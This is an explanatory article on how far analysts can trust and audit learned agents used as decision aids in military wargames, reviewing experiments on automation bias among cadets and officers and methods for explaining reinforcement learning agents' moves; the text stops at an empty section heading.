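# Trust and auditability of learned agents used as decision aids in wargaming

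## Wargames, decision aids and the agents that play them

A professional wargame is a model of a conflict in which people take the opposing sides, make decisions and deal with the consequences. Armed forces use wargames to train officers and test plans. The modern form goes back to Prussia in the 1820s, where an officer named von Reiswitz and his son wrote rules for playing out tactical manoeuvres. Researchers have recently built software agents that learn to play, and several armed forces hope to use them as decision aids, meaning tools that inform a human decision without making it. Such an agent might suggest a plan or play a credible enemy. The person who has to answer for its output is usually the analyst, who runs or studies the wargame and must defend its findings to a commander or planner.

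### Wargames and combat simulations

No single definition of a wargame is generally accepted, according to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Wargaming Handbook* (2017). NATO Allied Command Transformation's *NATO Wargaming Handbook* defines a wargame by three elements: players who make decisions, friction that makes those decisions hard (an active enemy, scarce resources, missing information), and consequences to which the players must respond. The players must be human. When an automated system makes the decisions, Allied Command Transformation calls the activity computer-assisted or simulation-assisted analysis rather than a wargame.

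In common usage, "wargame" has a looser meaning. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) describes "a wargame using AI players" in which two nuclear-armed states have a border dispute. *Are we ready for AI-powered wargaming? (Part 13)*, a June 2026 round-up in the newsletter Wargaming Weekly, reports that the wargaming researcher William Marcellino fears AI is erasing the line between wargaming and simulation.

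Wargames and combat simulations are worth distinguishing because they produce different kinds of evidence. A combat simulation is software that models how a fight unfolds from a starting position, using rules for movement, detection and damage. It can run without anyone making decisions during the fight. Building one is expensive, but an analyst can then run it thousands of times and change one input at a time. Analysts cannot repeat a wargame in that way, since players choose differently even from the same start. But players can explain their decisions afterwards, and NATO Allied Command Transformation treats those explanations as necessary material for the analysis. An analyst can run a learned agent as often as a simulation, but the agent makes a player's decisions, and the analyst cannot debrief it like a human player.

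Wargames also differ in purpose. Some are meant to teach the players, while others are meant to answer a question and produce a record that people can study. In 1966 Francis McHugh of the US Naval War College described these purposes as providing decision-making experience and decision-making information, and advised designers to pick one as the main aim. The UK Ministry of Defence gives an early example of the second kind, a five-month game of a war between Germany and France that Major General J. M. Grierson ran in 1905. The Admiralty had expected to ship the British Army across the Channel in seven days with 42 vessels. In the game only 22 vessels were in operation by the tenth day, the crossing took 34 days, and Germany won before the British could intervene. The game was useful even if a real crossing would not have taken exactly 34 days, because it exposed a flaw in the mobilisation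 plan, which the army and the Admiralty then reworked.

A single game can show that an outcome is plausible, but it gives no good estimate of how probable the outcome is. JAPCC, NATO's air power centre, likewise presents wargaming as a way to reveal what influences outcomes rather than to predict them. The analyst's work is therefore mostly careful design, recording and reporting. In the British Defence Experimentation and Wargaming Hub's *The Analysis-Led Wargaming Framework*, the analyst helps to design the game around a research question, plans in advance what data to collect, keeps unverified first impressions separate from verified findings, and attaches caveats about quality and confidence to the report.

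### Sides, plans and rulings

Blue is the friendly side and Red is the opposing side. A course of action is a candidate plan for one side that states which forces do what, where and when. Headquarters staffs play these plans through against Red's likely responses in a course of action wargame. The UK Ministry of Defence considers this probably the most common type of wargame in defence.

Adjudication means deciding what happens when the two sides' moves conflict. Suppose a Blue battalion attacks a town that Red holds. In free adjudication, an experienced officer judges the result. In rigid adjudication, the result comes from a table and a die roll, or from a computer model. In semi-rigid adjudication, the umpire starts from the table's result and may overrule it.

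The choice matters especially for agents that learn, because they usually practise inside a computer model for far longer than any human player would. A human umpire would disallow trucks crossing a swamp at full speed the first time it happened, but if the model allows it, an agent can come to depend on it.

### Scripted agents and learned agents

A scripted agent follows rules that people wrote. A very small one, controlling a single unit, might have three:

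1. If the unit is weak, withdraw.
2. If an enemy is in range, attack.
3. Otherwise, move towards the city.

The program checks the rules from the top and follows the first one that applies, so their order matters. If the author had put the withdrawal rule last, the unit would never have withdrawn, because "otherwise" already covers every remaining case. A reader can find that mistake by checking the rules by hand. Larger scripts are often written as behaviour trees, which arrange the same kind of checks in branches and are harder to follow. A few hundred units following simple rules can also produce a battle that the author did not foresee, but in both cases a reader can still trace each decision to a line that a person wrote.

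A learned agent gets its behaviour from training. One way to train it is reinforcement learning, which is trial and error aimed at collecting as much numerical reward as possible. Black and Darken (2024), of the US Naval Postgraduate School, explain it as a loop between an agent and its environment. Here the agent is a neural network, a very large formula whose adjustable numbers, called weights, determine its output. One turn of the loop for a single unit could go like this:

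1. The network receives the current state: where the units are, how strong they are, how far away the city is.
2. It gives each permitted action a probability, say 0.6 for advancing, 0.3 for holding and 0.1 for withdrawing, and the program draws one.
3. The simulation works out the result, and the reward function, a formula that the developers wrote, turns that result into a score. Taking the city might earn 10 points and losing a tenth of the unit's strength might cost 1.
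4. The training program shifts the weights slightly, so that actions which brought more reward than expected become likelier in similar states, and disappointing ones become rarer.

The mapping from states to actions is the agent's policy, which Black and Darken write as π(*s*, *a*), the probability of choosing action *a* in state *s*. Training looks for the policy that earns the most reward over the long run, with distant rewards discounted. The usual method multiplies a reward *k* steps ahead by γ^*k*, where γ is a number between 0 and 1. A city ten moves away is worth about 35 per cent of its points if γ is 0.9 and about 90 per cent if γ is 0.99. The developer's choice of γ affects whether the agent will give up a company now for a bridge later, but a commander who sees only the resulting plan would have no reason to suspect that γ exists.

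A table could hold the value of every action in every state of a tiny game, but chess has around 10^120 possible lines of play, and Black and Darken put realistic combat scenarios orders of magnitude beyond that. The network therefore has to generalize from the states it trained on to states it has never encountered. It does this through learned weights, so there are no written rules to inspect. *AI and Wargaming* (Goodman, Risi and Lucas, 2020), a study for the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, puts the cost of a single training run of AlphaZero, the program that mastered chess and Go, at more than $250,000. Costs on that scale are a reason to reuse one agent across many scenarios, including some that it never trained on.

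A large language model is also a learned agent, but its developers trained it mainly to continue text, and it has usually had no training on the game in question. Software describes the situation to the model in words, including which side it plays, what that side wants, where the forces are and which orders it may give. The software then extracts the orders from the model's reply, an umpire or a simulation resolves them, and the results go into the text for the next turn. There is no reward function for the scenario. The model's behaviour comes from its earlier training and the wording of its instructions, so a developer who wants a more cautious Red can rewrite a paragraph of the instructions instead of running many training games. If asked, the model will also give fluent reasons for every move, but those reasons may have had nothing to do with its choice.

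### Four uses, and what each asks of the analyst

The least demanding job for a learned agent is practice opponent. Black and Darken expect trained adversaries to push human players harder than scripts do and to expose their weaknesses. The important results are what the humans did and learned, so the analyst or instructor has to check that the lessons would hold against other opponents. For example, a player who wins because the agent never guards its left flank has learned a weakness of that agent, which other opponents may not share.

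An agent can also suggest unfamiliar ideas. The Defence Science and Technology Laboratory wanted the work that Goodman and colleagues reviewed to produce tactics that would get more out of existing equipment, or ways to use equipment not yet bought. The argument for seeking ideas from agents is that senior officers have mostly been through the same schools and careers, and that, as the economist Thomas Schelling observed, nobody can list the things that would never occur to him. The analyst should treat a surprising move as a hypothesis, because it may be a real tactic or another artefact of the simulation, as in the swamp example. Analysts can test the move by replaying it with altered assumptions, running it in a second simulation or showing it to people who know the weapons. They should give it little weight until some of these checks have been done.

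An agent that stands in for a real adversary is harder to judge, because winning is no longer evidence of quality. It may beat every Blue player without resembling any real general. Eliahu Niewood, who directs studies and analysis for the Department of the Air Force, said on 30 November 2026 that adversaries "may think differently than we do". Losey (2026), in *How AI Will Change the Way the Air Force Does Wargames*, also notes that China has fought no major regional conflict recently that the United States could have observed. The analyst must compare the agent's choices with doctrine, exercises and intelligence assessments, and acknowledge how limited that comparison is. If the agent was trained by reinforcement learning, the reward function needs the same scrutiny, because a Red agent whose reward function was written by American engineers pursues what they suppose Red wants.

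The last use is to recommend a plan. Software has helped with this since the 1970s. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) traces military decision support from intricate hand-built decision trees to systems that learn patterns from data, and describes how such systems can generate, evaluate and rank courses of action. Because a commander may act on the output, this use requires the most from the analyst, who has to set out the assumptions behind the plan, compare it with lower-ranked alternatives, look for the conditions under which it fails, and keep enough of a record for someone else to repeat the work.

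An agent that suits one of these jobs may be wrong for another. Black and Darken hope that reinforcement learning can either replicate realistic enemy strategies or generate new, optimised ones. An agent that succeeds at generating optimised strategies will tend not to play like a realistic enemy.

### Where armed forces use them now

Most of the public record is American. The Marine Corps is running a "Mindgame" tournament from 1 December 2026 to 1 April 2027, in which service members, government civilians and contractors play against an AI opponent in scenarios with drone swarms and carrier strike groups. *Military service members to square off against AI in ‘Mindgame’ tournament* (Harper, 2026) quotes the announcement that the opponent, from the company Strategy Robot, is "not a scripted computer opponent". Officials say it uses strategic reasoning and computational game theory, so it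 is unclear how much of its play comes from training. A large language model is used separately to discuss each game with the player afterwards.

In November 2025 the US Air Force asked industry for agents to represent "every entity" in a wargame. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Wants to Transform Its Wargames with AI*, these agents should play each other, play humans or join human teams, and the service also wants AI to develop courses of action for players to choose from. A year later, Niewood told Losey's readers that the Air Force intends to apply the same tools to both Blue and Red. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory announced a "GenWar Lab" for 2026 that would bring large language models into wargames and tabletop exercises.

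Evidence from elsewhere is more scattered. The July 2026 round-up in Wargaming Weekly's *Are we ready for AI-powered wargaming? (Part 14)* lists an evaluation of an AI-powered adversary in a NATO Arctic crisis game and an explainer on China's standards for "intelligent wargaming". Black and Darken report that China's armed forces had already begun using a system called Mozi in training and education, and that its designers intended it partly for creating and training AI agents.

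The largest operational trial on the public record is probably GE 26, a two-week US Air Force wargame with more than 150 participants that ended on 27 March 2026. It was the first operational use of WarMatrix, a system that combines existing models and data with AI. The Air Force says people keep control of planning and adjudication. *USAF GE 26 showcases new AI-enabled WarMatrix wargaming capability* (U.S. Air Force, 2026), the announcement, credits the system with "transparency, auditability and speed" and with a traceable record of decisions and evidence. It includes no test of transparency or auditability, and it does not mention learned agents among the players. In a later briefing, the Air Force listed Indo-Pacific Command and Central Command among the interested organisations and scheduled a first software release for winter 2026.

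An analyst who has to brief a result from any of these systems will want to know why the agent acted as it did, what it will do next time, and how to check. For the three-rule unit, the rules and a log of the game mostly answer all three questions. For a learned agent, answering one question may not answer the others. A complete log may let an auditor replay the game move for move without indicating why Red crossed the river, or whether it would cross again with the bridge down.

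## What it means to trust a learned agent

Before defending an agent's recommendation, an analyst has to decide whether to accept it. People usually discuss that decision using the word "trust" for three different things: trust, reliance and trustworthiness. Trust is an attitude, meaning how far a person believes the agent will do its job. Reliance is a behaviour, meaning whether the person acts on the agent's advice. Trustworthiness is a property of the agent, meaning how well it does its job under stated conditions. A questionnaire can measure trust and a log of accepted and rejected advice can measure reliance, but measuring trustworthiness requires testing the agent itself.

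Trusting an agent and using it often do not go together. An analyst may doubt an agent but use it anyway because headquarters has paid for it and a briefing is due the next day. Lushenko (2023), in *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies*, reported that officers' approval of these technologies need not mean they trust them. Research does not always separate the attitude from the behaviour. Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, defines trust as a decision to use a technology, based on the perception that it will perform reliably, but measures it by asking officers how much they trust a technology.

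Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, borrow the sociologist Niklas Luhmann's distinction between trust in a particular actor, which is built on knowledge or shared experience, and confidence, which rests on norms and institutions. A commander who has never watched an agent play may still have confidence in it because a test organisation approved it. Most commanders will probably be in that position, so their reliance on the agent can only be as sound as the testing.

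Automation bias is the usual name for relying on an automated aid more than its performance justifies. It produces errors of commission, where someone acts on wrong advice, and errors of omission, where someone fails to act because the aid gave no warning. In a wargame, an analyst might brief a bad plan because the agent recommended it, or overlook an attack on Blue's flank because the agent did not flag it. Algorithm aversion is the opposite fault, rejecting an aid in favour of one's own judgement despite evidence that the aid is better.

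Trusting an automated system too much and trusting it too little have both contributed to deaths. In 2003, faults in the Patriot air defence missile's automated tracking and identification systems played a part in two accidents that killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn add that established practice favoured the automated settings, so the organisation was partly responsible for the over-reliance. In 1988, the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification under extreme stress.

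### Why more trust is not the aim

The aim should be calibrated reliance, which means accepting an aid's advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. A hypothetical example shows how this differs from simply trusting the aid more. Suppose an aid recommends a course of action in each of 100 scenarios and is right in 80. An analyst working alone would be right in 60 per cent of any set of these scenarios. Whenever the analyst rejects the aid's answer, they work out their own.

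| What the analyst does | Bad answers rejected (of 20) | Good answers rejected (of 80) | Scenarios right at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the aid | 20 | 80 | 60 |
| Accepts everything | 0 | 0 | 80 |
| Rejects selectively | 10 | 4 | 76 + 0.6 × 14 = 84.4 |
| Rejects half of everything | 10 | 40 | 40 + 0.6 × 50 = 70 |

The selective analyst keeps 76 good answers and gets about 8 of the 14 rejected scenarios right. The analyst who rejects half of all answers catches the same ten mistakes but also discards 40 good answers, and so ends up with fewer correct answers than one who never checks.

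If a more persuasive interface led both analysts to accept all of the agent's advice, trust would go up in both cases. The sceptic's score would rise from 70 to 80, but the selective analyst's would fall from 84.4 to 80. The two cases would look the same in a study that reported only the rise in trust.

The arithmetic holds only if the analyst is as accurate on the rejected scenarios as on the others. That may well be false, since the scenarios that make an analyst suspicious may also be the hard ones. If the selective analyst got only 20 per cent of the 14 rejected scenarios right, the total would be 78.8, and accepting everything would have been better. Rejecting improves the total when the analyst's accuracy on the rejected scenarios is higher than the proportion of rejected answers that were right. That proportion is 4 in 14, or about 29 per cent, for the selective analyst. It is 80 per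 cent for the analyst who rejects half of everything, which someone who is normally right 60 per cent of the time is unlikely to reach.

The assumption also fails when a question has only two possible answers. Rejecting one answer then means choosing the other, so the last two rows of the table become 86 and 50. The main military experiments use a two-answer task, but in a wargame, an analyst who rejects a bad plan still has to find a good one.

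Wargames also lack the known correct answers that the example relies on, because a plan for a war that never happens has no result to check against. To measure calibrated reliance, a researcher must supply a standard, such as a score in an agreed simulation, the judgment of an expert panel, or errors planted in advance.

### Over-reliance and under-reliance in experiments

Horowitz and Kahn chose a task with known answers. About 9,000 adults in nine countries looked at pictures of aircraft and judged from the shape of the wings and tail whether each was friendly or hostile. Participants had five practice rounds with feedback, then ten rounds with 7 or 10 seconds for each picture and some features obscured. In most rounds, a team member described as either a human analyst or an AI algorithm then offered an opinion, and the participant could keep or switch their answer. The experimenters randomized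 whether the advice was correct and varied whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still in testing.

People who knew a little about AI were the most likely to switch their answers after AI advice. The probability of switching was 19 per cent among those least familiar with AI, 29 per cent among those in the middle, and 22 per cent among the most familiar. Horowitz and Kahn liken this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which slight knowledge of a subject brings overconfidence. Less skilled participants also switched more often. Those who got no practice aircraft right switched more than 25 per cent of the time after AI advice, compared with 18 per cent for those with a perfect practice score.

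People who scored below the median on a questionnaire about trust in AI took little notice of how much testing the algorithm had undergone, while those above the median switched substantially more often when it was well tested. People may therefore need some initial trust before test results influence them.

These switching rates measure reliance, but they don't distinguish good switches from bad ones, so a person who switches 29 per cent of the time may be gullible or sensible. A supplementary analysis comes closer to measuring correct reliance by comparing switches that corrected a mistake with switches that introduced one. Among people who had done badly in practice, the proportion of switches that corrected a mistake rose from around 50 per cent to nearly 70 per cent as their background in AI increased.

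Horowitz and Kahn's participants were members of the public. In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with the 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They then looked at AI advice in the easier rounds, where participants could check it against the picture.

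The cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9 per cent of trials and the public in 9.0 per cent. Among only the trials where the advice was wrong, and after adjustment for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI, the rates were 8.3 and 18.2 per cent. The difference is probably real, since the 95 per cent confidence intervals (4.4 to 12.1 and 15.0 to 21.3) do not overlap. Questionnaires alone would not have shown this difference in behaviour, because the two groups reported almost the same trust in AI, averaging 0.61 for the cadets and 0.59 for the public on a scale from 0 to 1.

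Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4 per cent of trials and the public in 45.1 per cent. They infer that under-reliance is the more common error, and that whatever protects cadets from bad advice does not make them more willing to take good advice. These percentages look much too high, because the analysis seems to include trials in which the cadet and the algorithm agreed from the start. If 236 cadets each played five easier rounds and got AI advice in about 44 per cent of them, there would be roughly 520 trials in total, and the analysis covers 516. A cadet who identified the aircraft correctly, received correct advice and kept the answer would then count as having rejected the advice. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the algorithm from confidence in one's first answer.

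The result on wrong advice is more reliable, because participants were counted only if they changed their answer. If anything, it understates the difference between cadets and the public. Cadets had scored 77 per cent during practice and the public 52 per cent, so cadets probably had more correct first answers that wrong advice could change.

Cadets also paid more attention than the public to the adviser's credentials. They switched in 8.5 per cent of cases when the adviser was described as well tested and 4.6 per cent when it was described as still in testing, while the public's rates were nearly the same (11.7 and 11.4 per cent). Kahn and colleagues regard this as a sign of good calibration. The cadets responded reasonably to what they knew, but doing so could not have helped them here, because the experimenters decided whether the advice was correct independently of how they described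 the adviser.

It is unclear whether West Point's training caused any of this, because the academy also selects its cadets, and the public took the test in 2022, three years before the cadets did. The experiment also could not detect errors of omission, because participants could revise an answer only after receiving advice.

A better agent may not prevent over-reliance either. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation bias errors with consistently accurate aids than with aids whose accuracy varied. An analyst who stops checking an agent that is right 95 times in 100 will still do well on average, but won't be checking the five times it is wrong, and one of those errors could be a plan that loses a division.

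In *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, a 2026 survey by the Institute for Security and Technology, 62 per cent of 42 experts on nuclear and other unconventional weapons put automation bias under time pressure among their top three AI risks for nuclear weapon systems. Their answers are evidence of expert concern and do not measure how often automation bias leads to errors.

### What senior officers say they trust

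In October 2023, Lushenko surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, who are much closer than cadets to deciding whether to adopt a learned planner. Most were aged between 36 and 55. They read nine descriptions of a new AI-enabled technology that the US Army was using in a large war, and rated their trust in it from 1 to 5. Lushenko randomly varied nine features of the technology, including its purpose, its precision, the degree of human control and the number of civilians killed. This design, called a conjoint survey, lets researchers estimate how much each feature contributes to the rating.

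Officers' trust clearly rose with the technology's precision. With the ratings converted to a scale from 0 to 1, average trust was 0.59 for moderate precision, 0.62 for substantial precision and 0.70 for maximum precision. The difference between moderate and maximum precision is a little under half a point on the original scale. Officers also trusted the technology more for gathering intelligence than for strikes, and more when it operated under international regulation.

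Trust increased with reliability, which is reassuring, but Lushenko told the officers how precise the technology was. An analyst with a new learned agent has to find that out, possibly from a contractor's presentation. The survey also measured only stated trust, since no officer had to accept or reject actual advice. Lushenko presents the results as evidence about strategic decision-making, but the survey described technology on ground, air or space platforms, so the results may not apply to software that recommends plans.

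### The studies behind RELAX

Charles River Analytics, a Massachusetts research company, has a $1.8 million contract from the Air Force Research Laboratory for RELAX (Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Explainability). The project aims to explain the decisions of reinforcement learning agents to the people who use them. Its principal investigator, Jeff Druce, also works on software that uses such agents to generate many courses of action.

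*FTCN Replay* (2025), an article in the electronic warfare trade magazine JED, describes user studies in which explanations improved people's understanding and use of an agent and their trust in it. The article presents these studies as part of RELAX, but on From the Crows' Nest, the podcast it is based on, Druce said that his team had done them "under a former project". That project was very probably CAMEL, Charles River's contribution to an explainable AI programme that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran from 2017 to 2021. Charles River's announcement of RELAX mentions several human studies but gives no results, so the published evidence is about CAMEL.

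*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) for Increasing User Trust in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Druce, Harradon and Tittle, 2021) describes a small early study using Amidar, an Atari game in which the player fills in a board while dodging enemies. The researchers had noticed that their agent seemed to have clever tactics but did much worse if they removed a single enemy. They showed three agents to 18 people, some of whom also saw an explanation of how each agent was doing and how it would do if the board changed. Average trust, on a scale from 1 to 5, was 3.32 with explanations and 2.6 without. The abstract calls this increase statistically significant, although the p-value in the paper (.058) is just above the usual threshold. Acceptance of the system rose more, from 2.67 to 4.02.

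The participants then looked at 36 frozen positions and predicted how well each agent would do. Those with explanations predicted only slightly better. Eighteen people are too few to rule out a real benefit, but the explanations made people like the agent more without clearly improving their sense of when it would fail, which is worrying for anyone buying such a system.

*Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (Druce, Niehaus and colleagues, 2021), a later Charles River study, tested reliance directly, using a small battle in the strategy game StarCraft II. The player defended a base with two groups of marines and could hand one group to a learned agent. The researchers had sabotaged the agent so that it performed badly in about a third of the attacks. For example, when an enemy was in the bottom left of the map and the player had an odd number of marines, the agent's marines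 would stop shooting and walk towards the enemy.

After studying explanations of the agent's past actions, participants made better choices about when to use it, and their scores improved. The researchers found no significant improvement without explanations. Some participants used their own marines to draw enemies out of the bottom left so that the fault would not appear. This goes beyond calibrated reliance, because they changed the situation to suit the agent. Druce said on the podcast that stated trust also rose. Charles River Analytics gives "enhanced user trust" as the headline result on its page about CAMEL, but the finding that people chose better when to use the agent is more useful to an analyst.

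Wrong ideas about the agent were hard to correct. Some players decided after a few failures that it was terrible and did not want to use it. Others rejected correct explanations because they thought no human would fail that way, or attributed human feelings to the agent, such as fear of big enemies. Staff officers might well do the same, because they have spent their careers working out what human commanders are thinking.

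The StarCraft study is the best evidence here that explanations can improve correct reliance, but its conditions were favourable. The participants were experienced players of the game, and the faults followed fixed rules that the researchers had written. A real agent's faults may be unknown beforehand and may not follow any rule short enough to explain.

Even well-calibrated trust in an agent can become outdated when developers retrain it. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) reports an online study in which people judged reinforcement learning agents before and after an update. By default, participants assumed that feedback had improved the agent. Side-by-side demonstrations chosen to highlight differences between the old and new behaviour weakened that assumption and improved the calibration of trust. An analyst who has learned one version's weaknesses should therefore ask to see what changed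 before using the next.

### Frontlines of Rasputitsa

The evidence so far on large language models in military wargames concerns their trustworthiness more than people's trust in them. NATO's Joint Warfare Centre held its first AI-enabled wargame experiment, Frontlines of Rasputitsa, on 28 November 2025. The centre's *From Strategy to Code* (2025) describes an assessment of language models in applying the rules, helping players, running a side on their own and generating scenarios.

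The experiment had three phases. In the first, AI played a complete game without people and produced a coherent story, but made critical procedural errors. In the second, people played with AI support, which was good at teaching the rules but weaker at applying them accurately. In the third, staff gave the AI the rules in a structured format, and its compliance and the clarity of its rulings improved significantly. The Joint Warfare Centre published no figures, so readers cannot tell how often the AI broke the rules before or after the change.

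The first phase points to a risk of over-reliance. A commander who reads only the account of the game will judge it by whether the story makes sense, and it did. The errors were in the procedure, and only someone who checked the moves against the rulebook would find them. The third phase suggests that trustworthiness depends on the whole set-up, not just the model, so a test of one set-up may be a poor guide to how far the same model can be trusted with differently written rules.

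The Joint Warfare Centre reported no measure of trust or reliance. Wargaming Weekly lists a 2026 series, *Trust & Skepticism*, on multi-agent wargaming as a way for people to engage critically with AI decision aids. Rulings would be a practical starting point for measuring whether people do so, because a ruling, unlike a recommended plan, has a right answer when the rulebook settles the question. An umpire could insert a few wrong rulings into a game and count how many the players challenge and how many correct ones they dispute.

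## Finding out why an agent chose its moves

Interpretability is the degree to which a person can find out why an agent chose an action. It is low for most learned agents because they compute a number for each action without recording a reason for it. The network described earlier gave each action a probability. Another common design gives each action a score, called a Q-value, which estimates how much reward the agent will collect from then on if it takes that action, and the program picks the action with the highest score. If the network scores moving a Red battalion to area A at 25 and moving it to area B at 20, the battalion goes to A. The network computes those scores by passing a description of the board through layers of multiplication and addition. An analyst who opens the files afterwards will find the weights, the board and the two scores, but no stored reason such as "area A is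 worth the casualties".

Printing all the scores is still worthwhile, because an analyst who sees that A beat B by only 5 points will not present A as the one sensible choice. Goodman and colleagues call this practice plan interrogation. With an agent that searches ahead, it can also cover the future moves that the agent simulated. But they warn that plan interrogation gives no direct evidence of why the agent made a particular decision.

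Most attempts to explain an agent's moves are post-hoc, meaning that a separate method produces the explanation after the agent has decided. Such an explanation can be plausible but wrong, so it needs to be checked for faithfulness, that is, whether it identifies what caused the decision. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviews more than 250 papers and sorts the methods by whether they explain a single action, a sequence of moves or a whole policy. A later section covers methods that turn the policy into readable rules.

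### Explaining the network and explaining the strategy

The question "Why did the battalion hold the bridge?" can be about the network or about the strategy. An answer about the network might be that the squares around the bridge and the strength of the nearest Blue unit had the most effect on the score. A developer looking for a bug wants this answer, but a commander would get little from it, even if it were correct. A commander wants an answer about the strategy, which might be that no other crossing will carry Blue's tanks and Red's reserves are two hours away.

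Andrulis, Meyer and colleagues (2020), in *Domain-Level Explainability*, argued that existing methods could not give experts the strategic reasons for an agent's moves. Drawing on scenario planning, they called for projections of what happens next, what-if cases, an account of the risks, and a warning when the situation is unlike anything the model can handle well. They also noted that experts normally judge an explanation against their own idea of the right move, which is a problem when the agent is very strong. Move 37 in AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol in 2016, for example, overturned what experts thought they knew about Go. Moves like that would make a learned planner worth having, but a method that can explain only the moves experts already agree with will fail on them.

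*Explaining Decisions of Agents in Mixed-Motive Games* (Orner, Maksimov and colleagues, 2024) came closer to a strategic answer for the board game Diplomacy, in which seven powers compete and sometimes help each other. The software fixes the move in question, simulates the next turn many times with the other players following their usual policies, and averages the results for each player. In one example, Austria helps Turkey to keep Italy out of Constantinople while attacking Venice, and the averages show the move as friendly to Turkey and hostile to Italy. In preliminary trials, Orner and colleagues had found that scores for each unit's contribution were hard to interpret and did not address relations between the players. The simulation method needs good models of the other players, which a wargame analyst may not have for a real adversary.

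### Five ways to produce an explanation

A saliency map shows which parts of the input have the most effect on the network's output. The software changes one part of the position, runs the network again and records how far the score moves. It repeats this for every part, then colours the map most brightly where the score moved most. Some versions blur small patches of the screen. Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, changed whole objects instead. They removed a tank, turned a friend into an enemy, or altered an object's health by 30 per cent. In the battalion's case, a bright spot on a Blue artillery battery near area B would mean that the scores depend on the battery. It would not show whether the battery made B less attractive because it was a danger or more attractive because it was a target.

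Reward decomposition splits the score into the types of reward that the developers put into the reward function. They have to arrange this before training. They train a separate forecast Q_*c* for each type of reward *c*, and in state *s* the agent chooses the action *a* with the highest sum:

Q(*s*, *a*) = Σ_*c* Q_*c*(*s*, *a*)

The battalion's scores might break down like this:

| | City | Kills | Losses | Total |
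|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area A | 20 | 15 | −10 | 25 |
| Area B | 5 | 30 | −15 | 20 |
| A minus B | 15 | −15 | 5 | 5 |

The agent chooses by adding up these numbers, so the breakdown is faithful to that calculation. An analyst can report that the agent preferred A although it forecast twice as many points for kills in B. A's advantage from the city cancels out B's advantage from kills, so A leads by the difference in losses. The analyst can also see how easily the choice could change. If the forecast for kills in B were 36 instead of 30, the battalion would go to B. A commander who valued the city half as highly would also prefer B, by 17.5 points to 15, at least if the forecasts stayed the same.

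The table does not show why the agent forecast heavier losses in B. The cause might be the artillery, a minefield or a fault in the simulation. The table also does not show whether any of the forecasts are accurate. The explanation omits anything the developers left out of the reward function, such as civilian deaths or the need to use the same road the next day, because those factors played no part in the decision.

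Kitware developed the open-source software *MIXTAPE* with Penn State University, using US Army funding. The software displays reward decomposition charts beside game replays, so a user can see when an agent put reaching an objective ahead of fighting. It also draws policies as diagrams of states and transitions, and groups agents by patterns in their networks' internal activity to show when they coordinate. Kitware describes controlled user studies as part of development but gives no results.

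Causal models attempt to show what an action leads to. Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2020), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens*, built one for an agent playing a reduced version of StarCraft II, with four actions and nine variables. It works in stages:

1. A person draws a graph of what affects what. For example, barracks affect the number of friendly units, which affects the number of enemy units destroyed.
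2. During the agent's training, the software fits an equation to each arrow.
3. To answer a "why" question, it follows the arrows from the chosen action to the reward and reports the beginning and end of the chain.
4. To answer a "why not" question, it calculates a similar chain for the rejected action and reports the differences.

To explain why the agent did not build barracks, the software compared the agent's one supply depot with the three that were best according to the model. Its explanation was that building a depot was better because it would give the agent more depots, and that the goal was to destroy more units and buildings. This has the form of a strategic reason, but it leaves out what the depots were for, which a staff officer would want to know.

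*CausalXRL* (Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller, 2026) removes the need to draw the graph by hand. Experts only name the features to track, such as the number of barracks on each side. The software replays many games and, for every pair of features, estimates how a change in one affects the other with the rest held constant. It keeps an arrow between them if the estimate is clearly above or below zero. In one graph from MicroRTS, a small strategy game for research, an arrow linked Blue's barracks to its ranged units, and another linked those units to fewer heavy units for Red.

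Zhang and colleagues say that these graphs model the agent's behaviour and are not meant to recover its internal reasoning. Some arrows may only restate the rules of the game, such as that barracks produce ranged units. To check the graphs' faithfulness, the researchers used them to predict the agent's actions. The predictions were correct 86.0 per cent of the time in a simplified MicroRTS, compared with 80.3 per cent for a decision tree. In a much simpler pole-balancing task, the decision tree did better, with 94.1 per cent against 91.4 per cent. Accurate predictions are some evidence that the graphs are faithful, but a model can predict an action without containing its cause.

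A counterfactual explanation describes a similar situation in which the agent would have acted differently, for example "if the bridge had been down, the battalion would have gone to B". *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (Gajcin, Rosero and Dusparic, 2026) compares four ways to find these situations, using an agent that moves bicycles between hire stations. One method trains a network to generate altered states. The other three search through states that the agent could actually reach, and one of these goes back to an earlier point to look for a different course of events.

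The generator needed more than half a day of preparation and then took under a millisecond for each answer, while the searches needed no preparation but took between 35 and 191 seconds on average. All the situations the searches found were physically possible, compared with only 82 per cent of the generator's. The generator could break constraints such as the number of bicycles a station can hold. A similar error in a wargame would be telling a commander that Red would have withdrawn if Blue had had more tanks than it owns. For a planner with a few minutes to spare, the slower methods look like the better choice.

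The simplest of the five methods is to watch the agent play many times and combine the results, usually as a heatmap of where each unit spent its time. US Army engineers who had trained an agent for a maritime wargame asked stakeholders what they needed to see. They then built prototype displays for mission planners and for the people who train agents: heatmaps of agents' paths, charts of training results, pictures of the network's weights, and graphs of ablation tests, in which engineers remove part of a system and measure the effect. Heatmaps are easy for a planner to read and show much of what the agent does, but the viewer has to infer why.

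### Red Force Response

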